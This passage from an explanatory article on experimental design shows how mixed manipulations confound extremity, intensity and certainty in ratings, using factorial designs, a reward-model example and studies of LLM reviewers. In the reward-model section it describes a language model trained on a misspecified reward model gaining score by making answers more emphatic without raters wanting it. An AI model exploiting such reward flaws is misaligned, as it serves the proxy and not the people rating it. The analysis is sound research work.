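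Tsujimura and Tagade point out that they studied one small model, had a modest amount of data and interpreted the clusters by hand. A firmer test would start with many more texts that people had rated separately for emotional force and certainty, and would check whether removing one direction made the model worse at predicting only one of the two ratings.

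## Why a mixed manipulation cannot attribute a rating change

Two properties can be distinct even when an experiment can't separate their effects. If every heated answer that raters see is also a confident one, we can't tell from their ratings whether they reacted to the heat or the confidence.

### The rating as a sum

Let E, I and C stand for extremity, intensity and certainty, each coded 0 for the low version and 1 for the high one. In the car example, E = 1 means a complete ban instead of a weekend closure, I = 1 means heated wording instead of calm, and C = 1 means "there is no doubt" instead of "probably". The average rating of any version is

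R = b₀ + bE·E + bI·I + bC·C + bEI·E·I + bEC·E·C + bIC·I·C + bEIC·E·I·C

Here b₀ is the rating of the baseline, and bE is the effect of switching to the ban while the tone stays calm and the answer stays hedged. The last four terms are interactions, which allow one property to change the effect of another. For example, raters might forgive a heated tone in someone who sounds unsure but resent it in someone who claims to have no doubt, which would make bIC negative. The equation has eight numbers for eight possible versions, so it can describe any pattern of average ratings.

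A mixed manipulation compares only two of the eight versions, the all-low one and the all-high one. The difference between them is

R(1, 1, 1) − R(0, 0, 0) = bE + bI + bC + bEI + bEC + bIC + bEIC

The experiment measures one number, the sum of seven unknown effects. Even if all the interactions are zero, three unknown effects remain. The table gives three invented sets of effects, with a baseline rating of 3.8 out of 5.

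| Case | bE, bI, bC | Strong version | Strong version with "probably" | Baseline with "no doubt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5, 0, 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| B | −0.9, −0.3, +0.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| C | −0.6, 0, +0.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Cases A and B both produce a drop of 0.5. If a developer put "probably" back into the strong version, the rating would stay the same in case A and fall by another 0.7 in case B. In case C, raters dislike the ban as much as they like the confidence, so the strong version scores the same as the baseline, and an experimenter might wrongly report that raters don't care how strong an answer is.

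### More raters, more rungs and a check on "strength"

More raters make the estimate of the sum more precise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two versions has a standard error of about 0.14 with 100 raters per version and 0.014 with 10,000. But cases A and B both predict a difference of exactly −0.5, so adding raters cannot distinguish between them.

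An experimenter might instead write a ladder of five versions, from mild to strong, in which the policy, the tone and the confidence all rise together. If t is the height of a rung, from 0 to 1, then E = I = C = t and the equation becomes

R = b₀ + (bE + bI + bC)t + (bEI + bEC + bIC)t² + bEIC·t³

The ladder does show whether ratings fall steadily or all at once. If each dimension has a linear effect on its own, the shape of the curve also separates the sum of the three main effects from the interactions, but it doesn't separate the main effects from each other. Without linearity, a bend in the curve could come from a single dimension, for instance if raters accept closures up to half the street-hours and reject anything larger. A steady decline across five rungs is not good evidence that "strength" itself lowers ratings, because "strength" is only a label for the three dimensions changing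 together.

Confirming that the strong version felt stronger doesn't help either, because a change in any of the three dimensions could produce that impression, as with Kochevar's check in the toothbrushing experiment. More specific questions are better but can still mislead. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a reader's perception of one feature may depend on other features of the text, so readers who call a heated answer "more certain" may be responding to its anger. Asking about the feature before collecting the rating can also draw attention to it and change the rating.

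Experimenters who read the texts themselves face a similar difficulty. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite answers to change one attribute. They note that reading the rewrites can confirm that the intended attribute changed, but works less well for catching unintended changes, such as those to grammar and tone.

### When the three mostly rise together

Researchers who collect existing answers instead of writing their own will usually find that the dimensions are correlated but not perfectly so. A regression can then estimate each effect separately, at a price. If every pair of dimensions has the same correlation ρ and there are no interactions, the variance of each estimated effect is larger than it would be with uncorrelated dimensions by a factor of

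(1 + ρ) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + 2ρ))

The table shows the practical consequences, assuming half the texts are high on each dimension and each text gets one rating.

| Correlation between each pair | Variance multiplied by | Ratings needed to match 200 uncorrelated ones | Texts per 1,000 that mix high and low levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 750 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 300 | 375 |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | about 1,360 | 75 |
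| 0.99 | 67 | about 13,400 | 7 or 8 |

The values in the other columns depend on the last column, which gives the share of texts that mix high and low levels. Texts that are low on all three dimensions or high on all three help to estimate only the baseline and the sum of the three effects. All the information about separate effects comes from the mixed texts, such as a calm demand for a total ban. At a correlation of 0.9, these make up only 7.5% of the collection.

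With 200 ratings and a standard deviation of 1, each effect has a standard error of about 0.14 when the dimensions are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9 the standard error is about 0.37, which is enough to hide intensity's effect of −0.3 in case B. At 0.99 it is about 1.2, larger than any effect in the three cases. The estimate of the sum of the three effects becomes more precise as the correlation rises, and its variance is 64% lower at 0.9 than at zero. The experimenter may therefore get a precise estimate of the total effect but imprecise estimates of the separate effects. The errors in the separate estimates offset each other, so if the regression overestimates the effect of certainty, it will tend to underestimate the other two.

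The few texts that are high on one dimension and low on another may also be unusual in other ways. Someone who writes furiously and still says "probably" might be joking or might write badly, and either would affect the estimates.

At a correlation of 1, the formula divides by zero because there are no mixed texts. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls the missing requirement positivity, which means that every group compared must include some cases at each level of the treatment. If doctors gave a heart transplant to every patient in critical condition, their records couldn't show how such patients would have fared without one. Similarly, if every call for a total ban is heated, the ratings can't show how people would respond to a calm one.

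Statistical software may produce an answer anyway. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, mention ridge regression as a strategy analysts use when variables are perfectly correlated. Ridge regression penalises large coefficients, and for a given total the penalty is smallest when the coefficients are equal. It would therefore give an estimate of roughly −0.17 for each dimension in both case A and case B, and every one of those estimates would be wrong.

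### Treatments with several versions

Epidemiologists have faced the same problem. In *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference*, Hernán and VanderWeele (2011) call a treatment compound if it can be carried out in many ways, such as "prevention of obesity". Its effect depends on how common each version is, and can be unpredictable when nobody knows which versions people received.

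*Causal Inference* illustrates this with a man called Zeus who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more, so gaining 20 kilograms has no single effect on him. The instruction "make the answer stronger" is just as vague. Under the effects in case B, a writer who demands a ban and makes the tone more intense would lower the rating by 1.2, while a writer who makes the tone more intense and drops the hedge would raise it by 0.4. Both could assign raters at random and call the result the effect of a strong answer.

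Experiments can disagree for this reason even when chance plays no part. The textbook describes two randomised trials of an operation, with identical populations and the same protocol, which did not say how to match patients with surgeons. Almost no patients died in the trial that sent high-risk patients to experienced surgeons, and many more died in the trial that assigned surgeons without regard to risk or experience.

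Spirtes and Scheines give an example that closely resembles a rating experiment. Suppose researchers study total cholesterol without knowing that it consists of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In the invented figures, the probability of heart disease is 0.4 when both are low, 0.8 when only LDL is high, 0.1 when only HDL is high and 0.3 when both are high. Raising both together lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.3, which makes cholesterol look almost irrelevant. Raising the total to a medium level can give a probability of either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which component rises. A randomised trial would produce one figure, and the data would not show that it depended on how the researchers had raised the total.

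A rater who objects to a ban on cars has no obvious reason to object equally to the words "no doubt". If raters did treat position extremity, rhetorical intensity and epistemic certainty as interchangeable, an experimenter could speak of the effect of "strength", just as the ambiguity of changing total cholesterol would be harmless if heart disease depended only on the total.

Research on text experiments reaches the same conclusion. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2021) shows that assigning whole texts at random doesn't identify the effect of a feature inside them, because unmeasured features may be responsible. Its review of past research found this risk in 66% of 29 survey experiments. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that experimenters would have to assume that any omitted feature that affects the response is uncorrelated with the measured ones. This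 assumption fails when an all-low text is compared with an all-high text, because the omitted dimensions are perfectly correlated with the measured one.

### Inferring one property from another

Suppose an experimenter changes the policy from a weekend closure to a total ban and leaves every other word alone. Readers may still imagine that the person who wants the ban is more certain or angrier. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) studied this problem in political science in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. They call two versions of a scenario information equivalent if both leave readers with the same beliefs about the scenario's background features.

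In their main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support using force against it. The text described the country as either a democracy or not a democracy. Readers of the democratic version tended to assume the country was richer, had a Christian majority and was an ally of the United States. With the simplest text, beliefs differed significantly on all ten background features the researchers asked about.

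Telling readers to think of the situation in general terms had little effect. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those subjects but left large ones on region and religion. The version that worked best told a story in which chance decided the type of government. An officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. If the president survives, so does the democracy, and if the president dies, the army takes over. This version greatly reduced most of the differences, which supports the researchers' explanation that readers told one fact infer others that usually accompany it in the real world.

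Extreme views and certainty tend to go together, as in Visser's surveys, so a reader can reasonably guess that a writer who demands a total ban is certain, even if the writer says "probably".

The experiment's result still shows what happens when an answer recommends a ban instead of a closure, since readers' inferences are part of what happens. But it can't isolate the effect of position with perceived certainty held fixed, because it includes an unknown contribution from the certainty that readers inferred. As Dafoe and colleagues put it, the measured effect then has no necessary relationship to the one of interest. The two can still support the same conclusion. In their experiment, every version of the text led to the same broad conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a democracy.

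### The same failure in a reward model

The equation in the first section for the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is known as the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the hidden score of an answer is a weighted sum of its three dimensions:

r = wE·E + wI·I + wC·C

If every pair in the training data sets an all-high answer against an all-low one, the difference in scores is always wE + wI + wC. The predicted chance that a rater prefers the strong answer depends only on this sum, so any three weights with the same sum fit the data equally well. Suppose raters in fact care only about certainty, so that the true weights are (0, 0, 0.9) and they choose the strong answer about 71% of the time. A developer trains a linear reward model whose weights all start at zero. After each comparison, training changes the weight on dimension j by

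η(y − P)xⱼ

where η is a small constant, y is 1 if the rater chose the strong answer and 0 otherwise, P is the model's current prediction, and xⱼ is how far the two answers differ on that dimension. Because xⱼ is 1 for all three, the three weights always change by the same amount. They end up at about (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), which predicts the raters' choices in the training data as well as the true weights do. The mistakes appear on new pairs.

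| New pair | True chance that raters prefer the first answer | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Certain against hedged, otherwise the same | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Heated against calm, otherwise the same | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Mild, calm and certain against extreme, heated and hedged | 0.71 | 0.43 |

In the last row, the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that most raters would reject. A language model trained to raise the reward model's predicted scores would also gain 0.3 for every answer it made more emphatic, though no rater had asked for emphasis.

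The even split depends on starting every weight at zero. If the weight on extremity had started at 0.2, training would have ended at about (0.43, 0.23, 0.23). Developers usually build reward models from language models that have already learned a lot about text, so it is hard to predict how training would split the weight among the three dimensions. Real preference data also contain pairs with different mixtures, which provide some information about the separate weights. The difficulty is then a version of the variance problem rather than a complete failure to separate the weights.

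There is some evidence that ordinary reward models credit the wrong properties. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs of answers in the usual way, then altered surface features of the preferred answers, such as formatting, length and tone, while trying to keep the content. Several kinds of alteration considerably changed the gap between the two answers' scores, and some reversed the preference. When they gave less weight in training to the pairs most sensitive to such edits, the smaller of their two models improved from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hardest part of a benchmark. They admit that the edits may occasionally have removed useful content, and they didn't test extremity or certainty separately.

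Researchers who examine a trained reward model can make the same mistake. Reber and colleagues point out that comparing the average reward of answers with and without an attribute can show a large effect even if the model ignores that attribute, and that unlimited data would not correct this. They had a language model reverse the sentiment of answers and then reverse it again. The rewards did not return to their original distribution, so the rewriting had changed something besides sentiment.

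They compare the first rewrite with the second instead of with the original, so that changes that occur in both rewrites, such as corrected typing errors, cancel out. This works only if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and with stance they probably would. A language model may make a proposal sound surer when making it more extreme and add hedges when making it milder again, and those changes would not cancel.

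### When the combined effect is the right one

Not everyone needs to know which dimension changed a rating. Real answers combine a position, a tone and a level of confidence, and a developer often has to choose between finished answers. If the baseline scores 3.8 and the strong version 3.3, the baseline is the better choice for those raters, whatever caused the difference.

VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, defend combined effects in medicine on similar grounds. Surgeons differ in skill, so "surgery" is several treatments. But a patient deciding on an operation who can't choose the surgeon needs to know the average outcome across surgeons. A health service comparing surgery with radiation also needs the average, because the best surgeon can't perform every operation.

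*The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of changing one attribute while the rest of the text stays fixed from the effect of assigning a text with a certain label, which may change other attributes too. In these terms, the defence is about the second effect, which is well defined and which a mixed manipulation with random assignment can estimate.

Another argument for mixed manipulations is that measuring effects separately sometimes involves texts that nobody would write. Dafoe and colleagues found a similar limit when they added details to their scenarios, because some combinations, such as a Western European democracy that tries criminals under Sharia law, do not exist in reality. The car sentence that combines "for heaven's sake" with "probably" is a milder case, and raters' responses to it may be a poor guide to how they respond to ordinary anger.

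This is a good argument for reporting the combined effect, provided that the combination in the experiment matches the one in use. Some medical trials leave details of a treatment open so that the versions resemble those in normal practice. A rating experiment could likewise sample answers that AI systems give, instead of using one strong answer that an experimenter wrote. The result would still apply only to that mixture, and not to next year's models if they take the same positions with more hedges.

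A developer also can't use the combined effect to decide whether to change the policy, the tone or the confidence. Nor is it a reliable basis for a reward model, which has to score combinations that raters never saw. The comparison can also miss an answer that is better than both of those tested. In case C the two answers tie at 3.8, so a developer could fairly choose either, but the weekend closure with "there is no doubt" would have scored 4.4.

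## Experimental designs that separate the three dimensions

An experimenter can use a full factorial design to find out whether the policy, the tone or the confidence lowers a rating. Box and Hunter (1961) define this design in *The 2k Fractional Factorial Designs* as one that includes every combination of levels. With two levels of each factor, the car answer has eight versions. If the experimenter assigns raters to versions at random, differences between the average ratings come only from the versions and from chance.

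### Eight versions of one answer

The table gives all eight answers about cars with invented average ratings out of 5. The baseline (3.8) and the strongest version (3.1) have the same ratings as in the first section.

| Extremity | Intensity | Certainty | Answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | "Cities should probably close some central streets to cars at weekends." | 3.8 |
| High | Low | Low | "Cities should probably ban all private cars from the whole centre." | 3.2 |
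| Low | High | Low | "For heaven's sake, cities should probably kick cars out of some central streets at weekends!" | 3.5 |
| Low | Low | High | "There is no doubt that cities should close some central streets to cars at weekends." | 4.2 |
| High | High | Low | "For heaven's sake, cities should probably kick all private cars out of the whole centre!" | 2.9 |
| High | Low | High | "There is no doubt that cities should ban all private cars from the whole centre." | 3.6 |
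| Low | High | High | "For heaven's sake, there is no doubt that cities should kick cars out of some central streets at weekends!" | 3.7 |
| High | High | High | "For heaven's sake, there is no doubt that cities should kick all private cars out of the whole centre!" | 3.1 |

The main effect of a dimension is the average rating of the four versions that are high on it minus the average of the four that are low:

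Extremity: (3.2 + 2.9 + 3.6 + 3.1)/4 − (3.8 + 3.5 + 4.2 + 3.7)/4 = −0.6

Intensity: (3.5 + 2.9 + 3.7 + 3.1)/4 − (3.8 + 3.2 + 4.2 + 3.6)/4 = −0.4

Certainty: (4.2 + 3.6 + 3.7 + 3.1)/4 − (3.8 + 3.2 + 3.5 + 2.9)/4 = +0.3

These comparisons are fair because the design is balanced. The four certain answers include two bans and two closures, and two are calm and two are heated. The same is true of the four hedged answers, so policy and tone cancel out when we compare the groups. In this example, the main effects add up to the 0.7 drop between the baseline and the strongest version, and they show that raters liked the confidence and disliked the other two changes.

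An interaction is a difference between two effects. Certainty raises the rating by 0.4 among calm answers (from 3.8 to 4.2 for the closure and from 3.2 to 3.6 for the ban), but by only 0.2 among heated answers. The interaction between intensity and certainty is therefore 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The same calculation gives zero for the other two pairs of dimensions. The three-way interaction is also zero, because the interaction between intensity and certainty is −0.2 for both the ban and the closure.

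The main effect of certainty, 0.3, is the average of 0.4 and 0.2. A developer whose AI system always answers calmly should use 0.4. This is also the value of bC in the rating equation, because that equation measures each effect from the baseline.

### Combinations that sound odd

Raters may mark down the two answers that combine "for heaven's sake" with "probably" just because the combination sounds strange. If this lowered each answer's rating by 0.4 points, the main effect of certainty would rise from 0.3 to 0.5 and that of intensity would change from −0.4 to −0.6, even though raters felt no differently about certainty or intensity themselves.

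Leaving the odd answers out has its own price. If the experimenter drops only the heated, hedged ban, the other seven ratings can't show whether there is a three-way interaction. Assuming that there is none, we can work out the missing rating by adding and subtracting the other seven:

3.1 − 3.6 − 3.7 + 3.2 + 3.5 + 4.2 − 3.8 = 2.9

This is the right answer, but the variance of the estimate is seven times that of a directly measured rating, because the random errors in all seven averages contribute to it.

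Dropping both heated but hedged answers loses much more information. The experimenter can then measure the effect of certainty only among calm answers and the effect of tone only among answers expressed with certainty, and can't measure the interaction between certainty and tone. Comparing the remaining certain answers with the remaining hedged ones would give 3.65 − 3.50 = 0.15, less than half the 0.4 found among calm answers. The figure is too low because half the certain answers are heated and none of the hedged ones are.

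It is usually better to make the odd answers sound more natural. Someone can be furious about traffic and unsure of the remedy, as in "For heaven's sake, how long must this go on? Cities should probably ban all private cars from the whole centre." The experimenter would need to add the same question to all four heated versions, because it implies a complaint about the present situation. A separate group of readers could rate how natural each version sounds. If the heated, hedged answers still sound less natural than the others, the experimenter can report the effects with and without them.

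### Half the design and what it confuses

Some experiments have too many combinations to test. *Emotional expression in music* describes a study of how seven features of music affect the emotion that listeners hear. Every combination of the features would have required 14,400 trials, so the researchers chose a balanced selection. With three dimensions of stance, an experimenter could similarly use four of the eight answers:

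| Answer | Extremity | Intensity | Certainty | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, hedged ban | High | Low | Low | 3.2 |
| Heated, hedged closure | Low | High | Low | 3.5 |
| Calm, certain closure | Low | Low | High | 4.2 |
| Heated, certain ban | High | High | High | 3.1 |

Each dimension is high in two answers and low in two, and no two dimensions always change together. This is much better than comparing only the mildest answer with the strongest. But the estimated effect of extremity is now (3.2 + 3.1)/2 − (3.5 + 4.2)/2 = −0.7, compared with −0.6 in the full design.

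The error comes from the interaction between intensity and certainty. In both bans, tone and certainty are at the same level (both low or both high), and in both closures they are at different levels. Comparing bans with closures therefore also compares matched answers with mismatched ones. Statisticians say that the main effect is aliased with the interaction, and the half design estimates their combination:

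−0.6 + (−0.2)/2 = −0.7

*Generators and defining relationships*, a teaching text on experimental design, shows that in a half design with three factors, each main effect is aliased with the interaction between the other two. Intensity is therefore aliased with extremity × certainty, and certainty with extremity × intensity. Our example has neither of these interactions, so the half design estimates both effects correctly, at −0.4 for intensity and +0.3 for certainty. But an experimenter with only the four ratings couldn't know which of the three estimates to trust.

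Running the other four answers solves the problem, according to guidance on such designs from NIST, the US standards agency. In these four, the interaction enters the estimate with the opposite sign, and the estimated effect of extremity is −0.5. Averaging the estimates from the two halves gives the correct −0.6.

*The Role of Machine Learning and Design of Experiments*, a review of methods in biomaterials research, advises using fractional designs only when interactions are likely to be negligible compared with the main effects. That is a risky assumption for stance, since raters could easily react differently to anger when the speaker claims to have no doubt. The half design also saves only four short texts, because a given number of ratings measures a main effect equally precisely whether the experimenter spreads them over four texts or eight. It becomes more attractive if the experimenter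 also wants to vary length, format and source, because six factors at two levels give 64 combinations.

### How many ratings to collect

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is usually considered small. Suppose an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of this size with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of ratings needed is

N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 784

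Here 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Spread over eight versions, this is 98 ratings per version.

The same 784 ratings can be used to test all three dimensions, because every rating counts once in each comparison. Three separate experiments, each changing one dimension, would need 2,352 ratings and could not measure interactions. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* makes a similar case for IMPROVE-2, a trial that used a factorial design to test components of a therapy for depression. One alternative was to run seven separate experiments. The trial's planners also wanted an 80% probability of detecting an effect of 0.2, but they set the significance threshold at 10% and so calculated that they needed only 632 participants. They accepted more false positives to avoid ruling out a useful component too early. An experimenter screening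 many ways of wording an answer might reasonably do the same.

Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many ratings as detecting a main effect of the same size. To test whether certainty matters less in heated answers, the experimenter has to estimate its effect once in heated answers and once in calm ones, each time from half of the ratings. Halving the data doubles the variance of each estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of a main effect. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the two effects takes about 3,136 ratings, four times the 784 needed for a main effect of 0.2. A difference of 0.1 would take more than 12,500.

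Published sample sizes for interactions can look much smaller because many statisticians define an interaction as half the difference between the effects. By that definition, an interaction of 0.2 needs no more ratings than a main effect of 0.2, but it means the certainty effects differ by 0.4.

These numbers assume independent ratings, as when each person rates one answer. If people rate several answers each, a generous rater gives several high scores, and the analysis has to account for this correlation. Raters who see two versions of the same answer side by side may also guess what the experiment is about.

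### Several topics and several wordings

Even 10,000 ratings of these eight answers would leave doubt about what caused the effects, because all four heated versions contain the phrase "for heaven's sake". Some raters may object to it on religious grounds or find it old-fashioned, and the experimenter would report their reaction as an effect of intensity.

We can estimate the size of the problem. Suppose that rewording an answer, with all three dimensions unchanged, shifts its average rating by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. With N ratings, T different texts and a standard deviation of 1 for individual ratings, the standard error of a main effect is

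√( 4/N + 4 × 0.2²/T )

A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 if its standard error is about 0.07 or less. With eight texts, the standard error is 0.16 with 784 ratings and still 0.14 with unlimited ratings. Reaching 0.07 takes at least 32 texts, however many people take part. With 80 texts, or ten per combination, about 1,290 ratings are enough.

Using different topics also helps because raters may welcome confidence in an answer about recycling and resent it in one about immigration. A result from the car question alone is weak evidence about either. An experimenter could therefore write all eight versions for each of ten topics. An unpopular topic would then lower the ratings of all eight versions equally, so it would not distort the effects.

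The wording should vary across topics too. One set could express certainty with "there is no doubt that", another with "certainly" and a third with "clearly", and the heated phrases could vary in the same way. If the effect of certainty appears with all three expressions, it probably doesn't depend on any one of them.

### Describing the change in words

Persuasion researchers have often checked their texts by asking participants how the texts came across. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, objected that this confuses a property of a message with its effect on readers. He imagined a researcher who compares a long message with a short one and asks participants how long each seemed. Even if they noticed no difference, the messages would still differ in length.

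O'Keefe mainly criticised defining a message by its effects. Some researchers had defined a strong fear appeal as one that frightens people more, and a vivid message as one that people perceive as vivid. In research on the elaboration likelihood model, which Sparks and Areni used in their study of powerless style, a strong argument is one that gives people mostly favourable thoughts when they think about it. A study that defines fear appeals by their effects can show that frightening messages persuade, but not what a writer should put in a message to make it frightening.

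He recommended defining each variation by features of the text itself and treating readers' impressions as a possible step between the text and its effect. Researchers often collected these impressions but used them only as a check. For example, studies of appeals to guilt commonly reported that the message made people feel guiltier and that it persuaded them, but not whether the people who felt guiltier were the ones it persuaded.

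For the car answers, the experimenter states exactly what changes, such as the share of street-hours closed or the words that replace "probably". If raters don't find the writer of the certain version any surer, the texts still differ as described, and the experimenter has learned that "there is no doubt that" did not convey greater certainty to those raters.

O'Keefe acknowledged that features of a message are not always easy to separate from responses to it, and gave "meaning" as an example. This seriously limits his argument for expressed certainty, which we have defined as what a text conveys. A word such as "perhaps" can serve different purposes, so someone has to read the sentence to tell which one it serves. His argument works best for position extremity, which we can calculate from the policy. For intensity and certainty, an experimenter needs both an exact description of the wording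 and readers' judgments of it.

### Asking judges what else changed

These judges should be different people from the raters. Each judge reads a text and scores it on all three dimensions, for instance how far the policy would go, how emotional or emphatic the wording is, and how sure the writer claims to be. The experimenter then calculates how much each change affected each score. The table shows an invented result on seven-point scales.

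| Change to the text | Judged extremity | Judged intensity | Judged certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure to ban | +3.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Calm to heated | 0.0 | +2.8 | +0.5 |
| Hedged to certain | 0.0 | +1.4 | +2.5 |

All three changes had the intended effect (3.2, 2.8 and 2.5), but reporting only those figures would hide the unintended effects shown in the other six. One of these is large. "There is no doubt that" made the answers seem more certain, but it also made them seem more emphatic, half as much as the deliberate change of tone did. The experimenter could try a plainer expression, such as "certainly", with new judges.

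A report should give the size and margin of error of each off-target movement. With only a few judges, a movement of 1.4 might not be statistically significant, and reporting only "no significant difference" would hide it.

### Rewriting research papers to sound more confident

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested in *Style over Substance?* whether language models that review research papers favour confident writing. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference, with 24 from each of 21 subject areas. It made two versions of each paper, one more confident and one less confident. The instructions specified which kinds of hedges and boosters to add or remove, and prohibited changes to facts, results, technical terms and citations. Using hundreds of papers largely prevents the results from depending on the quirks of a few texts.

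They checked certainty by counting words, much as O'Keefe would have advised. They also compared the content of each rewrite with that of the original, using several automatic measures. The table shows the main results.

| Version | Boosters per 1,000 words | Hedges per 1,000 words | Similarity of meaning (maximum 1) | Factual consistency (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 1.5 | – | – |
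| More confident | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Less confident | 0.7 | 13.6 | 0.998 | 0.895 |

The cautious rewrite had about nine times as many hedges as the original, while the confident rewrite could have only slightly fewer, because the original had so few. Hedges accounted for part of the lower consistency score, since the score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedges and boosters before comparing the texts.

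A rewrite can score high on similarity to the original and still change its claim. In a published example, the confident rewrite changed a statement that papers in different styles "also differ" in content to "invariably differ", a logically stronger claim. The cautious rewrite changed a method's "preserving" the content of papers to "seeking to preserve" it. This no longer claims that the method succeeds, and a reviewer could reasonably prefer one that does.

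The study also did not measure intensity. The instructions for the confident version ruled out emotional and promotional language, which probably limited the difference in intensity, but nobody checked whether the rewrites sounded more emphatic. The results therefore apply to "confident wording" as Claude Opus 5 produced it, and it is unknown how much tone contributed to them.

All six language models acting as reviewers gave the confident version the higher score between 1.3 and 7.0 times as often as the cautious one. That comparison alone can't show whether they rewarded confidence or penalised caution, but the researchers also had the original papers reviewed. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly lower than the originals. Only two scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, and another two scored them significantly lower. Much of the effect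 therefore seems to be a penalty for heavy hedging.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues then edited hedges and boosters separately. The table shows the percentage of papers whose score rose and the percentage whose score fell after each edit.

| Edit | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words | GPT-5.5 (rose / fell) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (rose / fell) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (rose / fell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
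| Remove boosters from the confident version | 0.7 to 0.7 | 3.2 to 1.4 | 14 / 15 | 14 / 23 | 28 / 31 |
| Add hedges to the confident version | 0.7 to 7.0 | 3.2 to 3.3 | 7 / 23 | 6 / 39 | 26 / 40 |
| Add boosters to the cautious version | 13.6 to 12.3 | 0.8 to 2.9 | 7 / 21 | 12 / 23 | 22 / 37 |

The two columns of counts are a good example of reporting unintended changes. Adding boosters to the cautious version also removed a few hedges, but removing hedges should have raised the scores, so it can't explain why they fell.

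The last row is a real case of an odd combination, in which adding boosters to a heavily hedged paper made it do worse, perhaps because phrases such as "clearly appears to suggest" sound confused. The researchers made these edits with word lists and simple rules, which may also have made some sentences clumsy. Clumsiness could explain part of the effect of added hedges too. Whether the cause was confusion or clumsiness, the effect of a booster depended on the words around it, which is an interaction.

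In a smaller test with 126 papers, the researchers varied both confidence and whether the English resembled a native or a non-native writer's. When they compared non-native but confident papers with native but cautious ones, all six reviewers gave the confident version the higher score more often, four of them significantly so.

The native style had shown almost no effect by itself, perhaps because the rewrites were too subtle to notice. To test this, the researchers told the reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then gave the native version the higher score 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, compared with 1.2 times on the same papers under the standard instructions. GPT-5.5 could evidently detect the difference, so subtlety probably doesn't explain the small effect under the standard instructions. An experimenter who finds no effect of tone on approval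 could similarly ask some raters to judge tone directly, to check that they can detect the difference.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Rewriting a paper can change its score in ways nobody intended. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the original papers an average of 5.29 out of 10, the confident rewrites 4.74 and the cautious rewrites 4.52. The confident rewrites lost 0.55 points and the cautious ones 0.77, so much of the loss may come from something that both rewrites share. Comparing the cautious rewrites only with the originals could therefore overstate the effect of caution, since they scored only 0.22 points below the confident rewrites.

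RATE, the method by which Reber and colleagues test reward models, also compares two rewrites. It has five steps:

1. Label each answer 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Have a language model rewrite the answer to the opposite label and change nothing else.
3. Have it rewrite that version back to the original label.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
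5. Average the differences separately for answers that began with label 1 and label 0, then combine the two averages in proportion to the number of answers in each group.

Human ratings could replace the reward model's scores without any other change.

The researchers tested the method on an attribute that should have no effect, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and corrected the errors without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. When it rewrote the review again to start with "It", the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

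RATE relies on two assumptions. One, as we have seen, is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The other is that the score is a sum of two parts, f for the attribute (along with everything that rewriting leaves alone) and g for the unintended changes. If u₁ stands for the unintended changes in the version with the attribute and u₀ for those in the version without it, the average difference is

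f(1) − f(0) + average of g(u₁) − average of g(u₀)

Under the first assumption, the last two averages are equal, so only the effect of the attribute remains. Reber and colleagues describe these assumptions as sufficient conditions, intended to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate.

In the vowel experiment, RATE's estimate stayed close to zero as the researchers added more typing errors. The estimates from comparing original reviews with each other and from comparing originals with single rewrites drifted further from zero. In another test, the researchers measured how the length of a review affected its score from a program that detects positive sentiment. This effect should also be about zero, and RATE's estimate stayed near zero even when nearly all the long reviews were positive.

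On real reward models, RATE estimated a larger effect of sentiment, and much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, than a simple comparison of existing answers with and without each attribute. One reward model had been designed to correct another's biases, including a preference for long answers. According to RATE, this model had reduced that preference by less than the simple comparison suggested, and may have started to penalise complexity.

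### When the errors do not cancel

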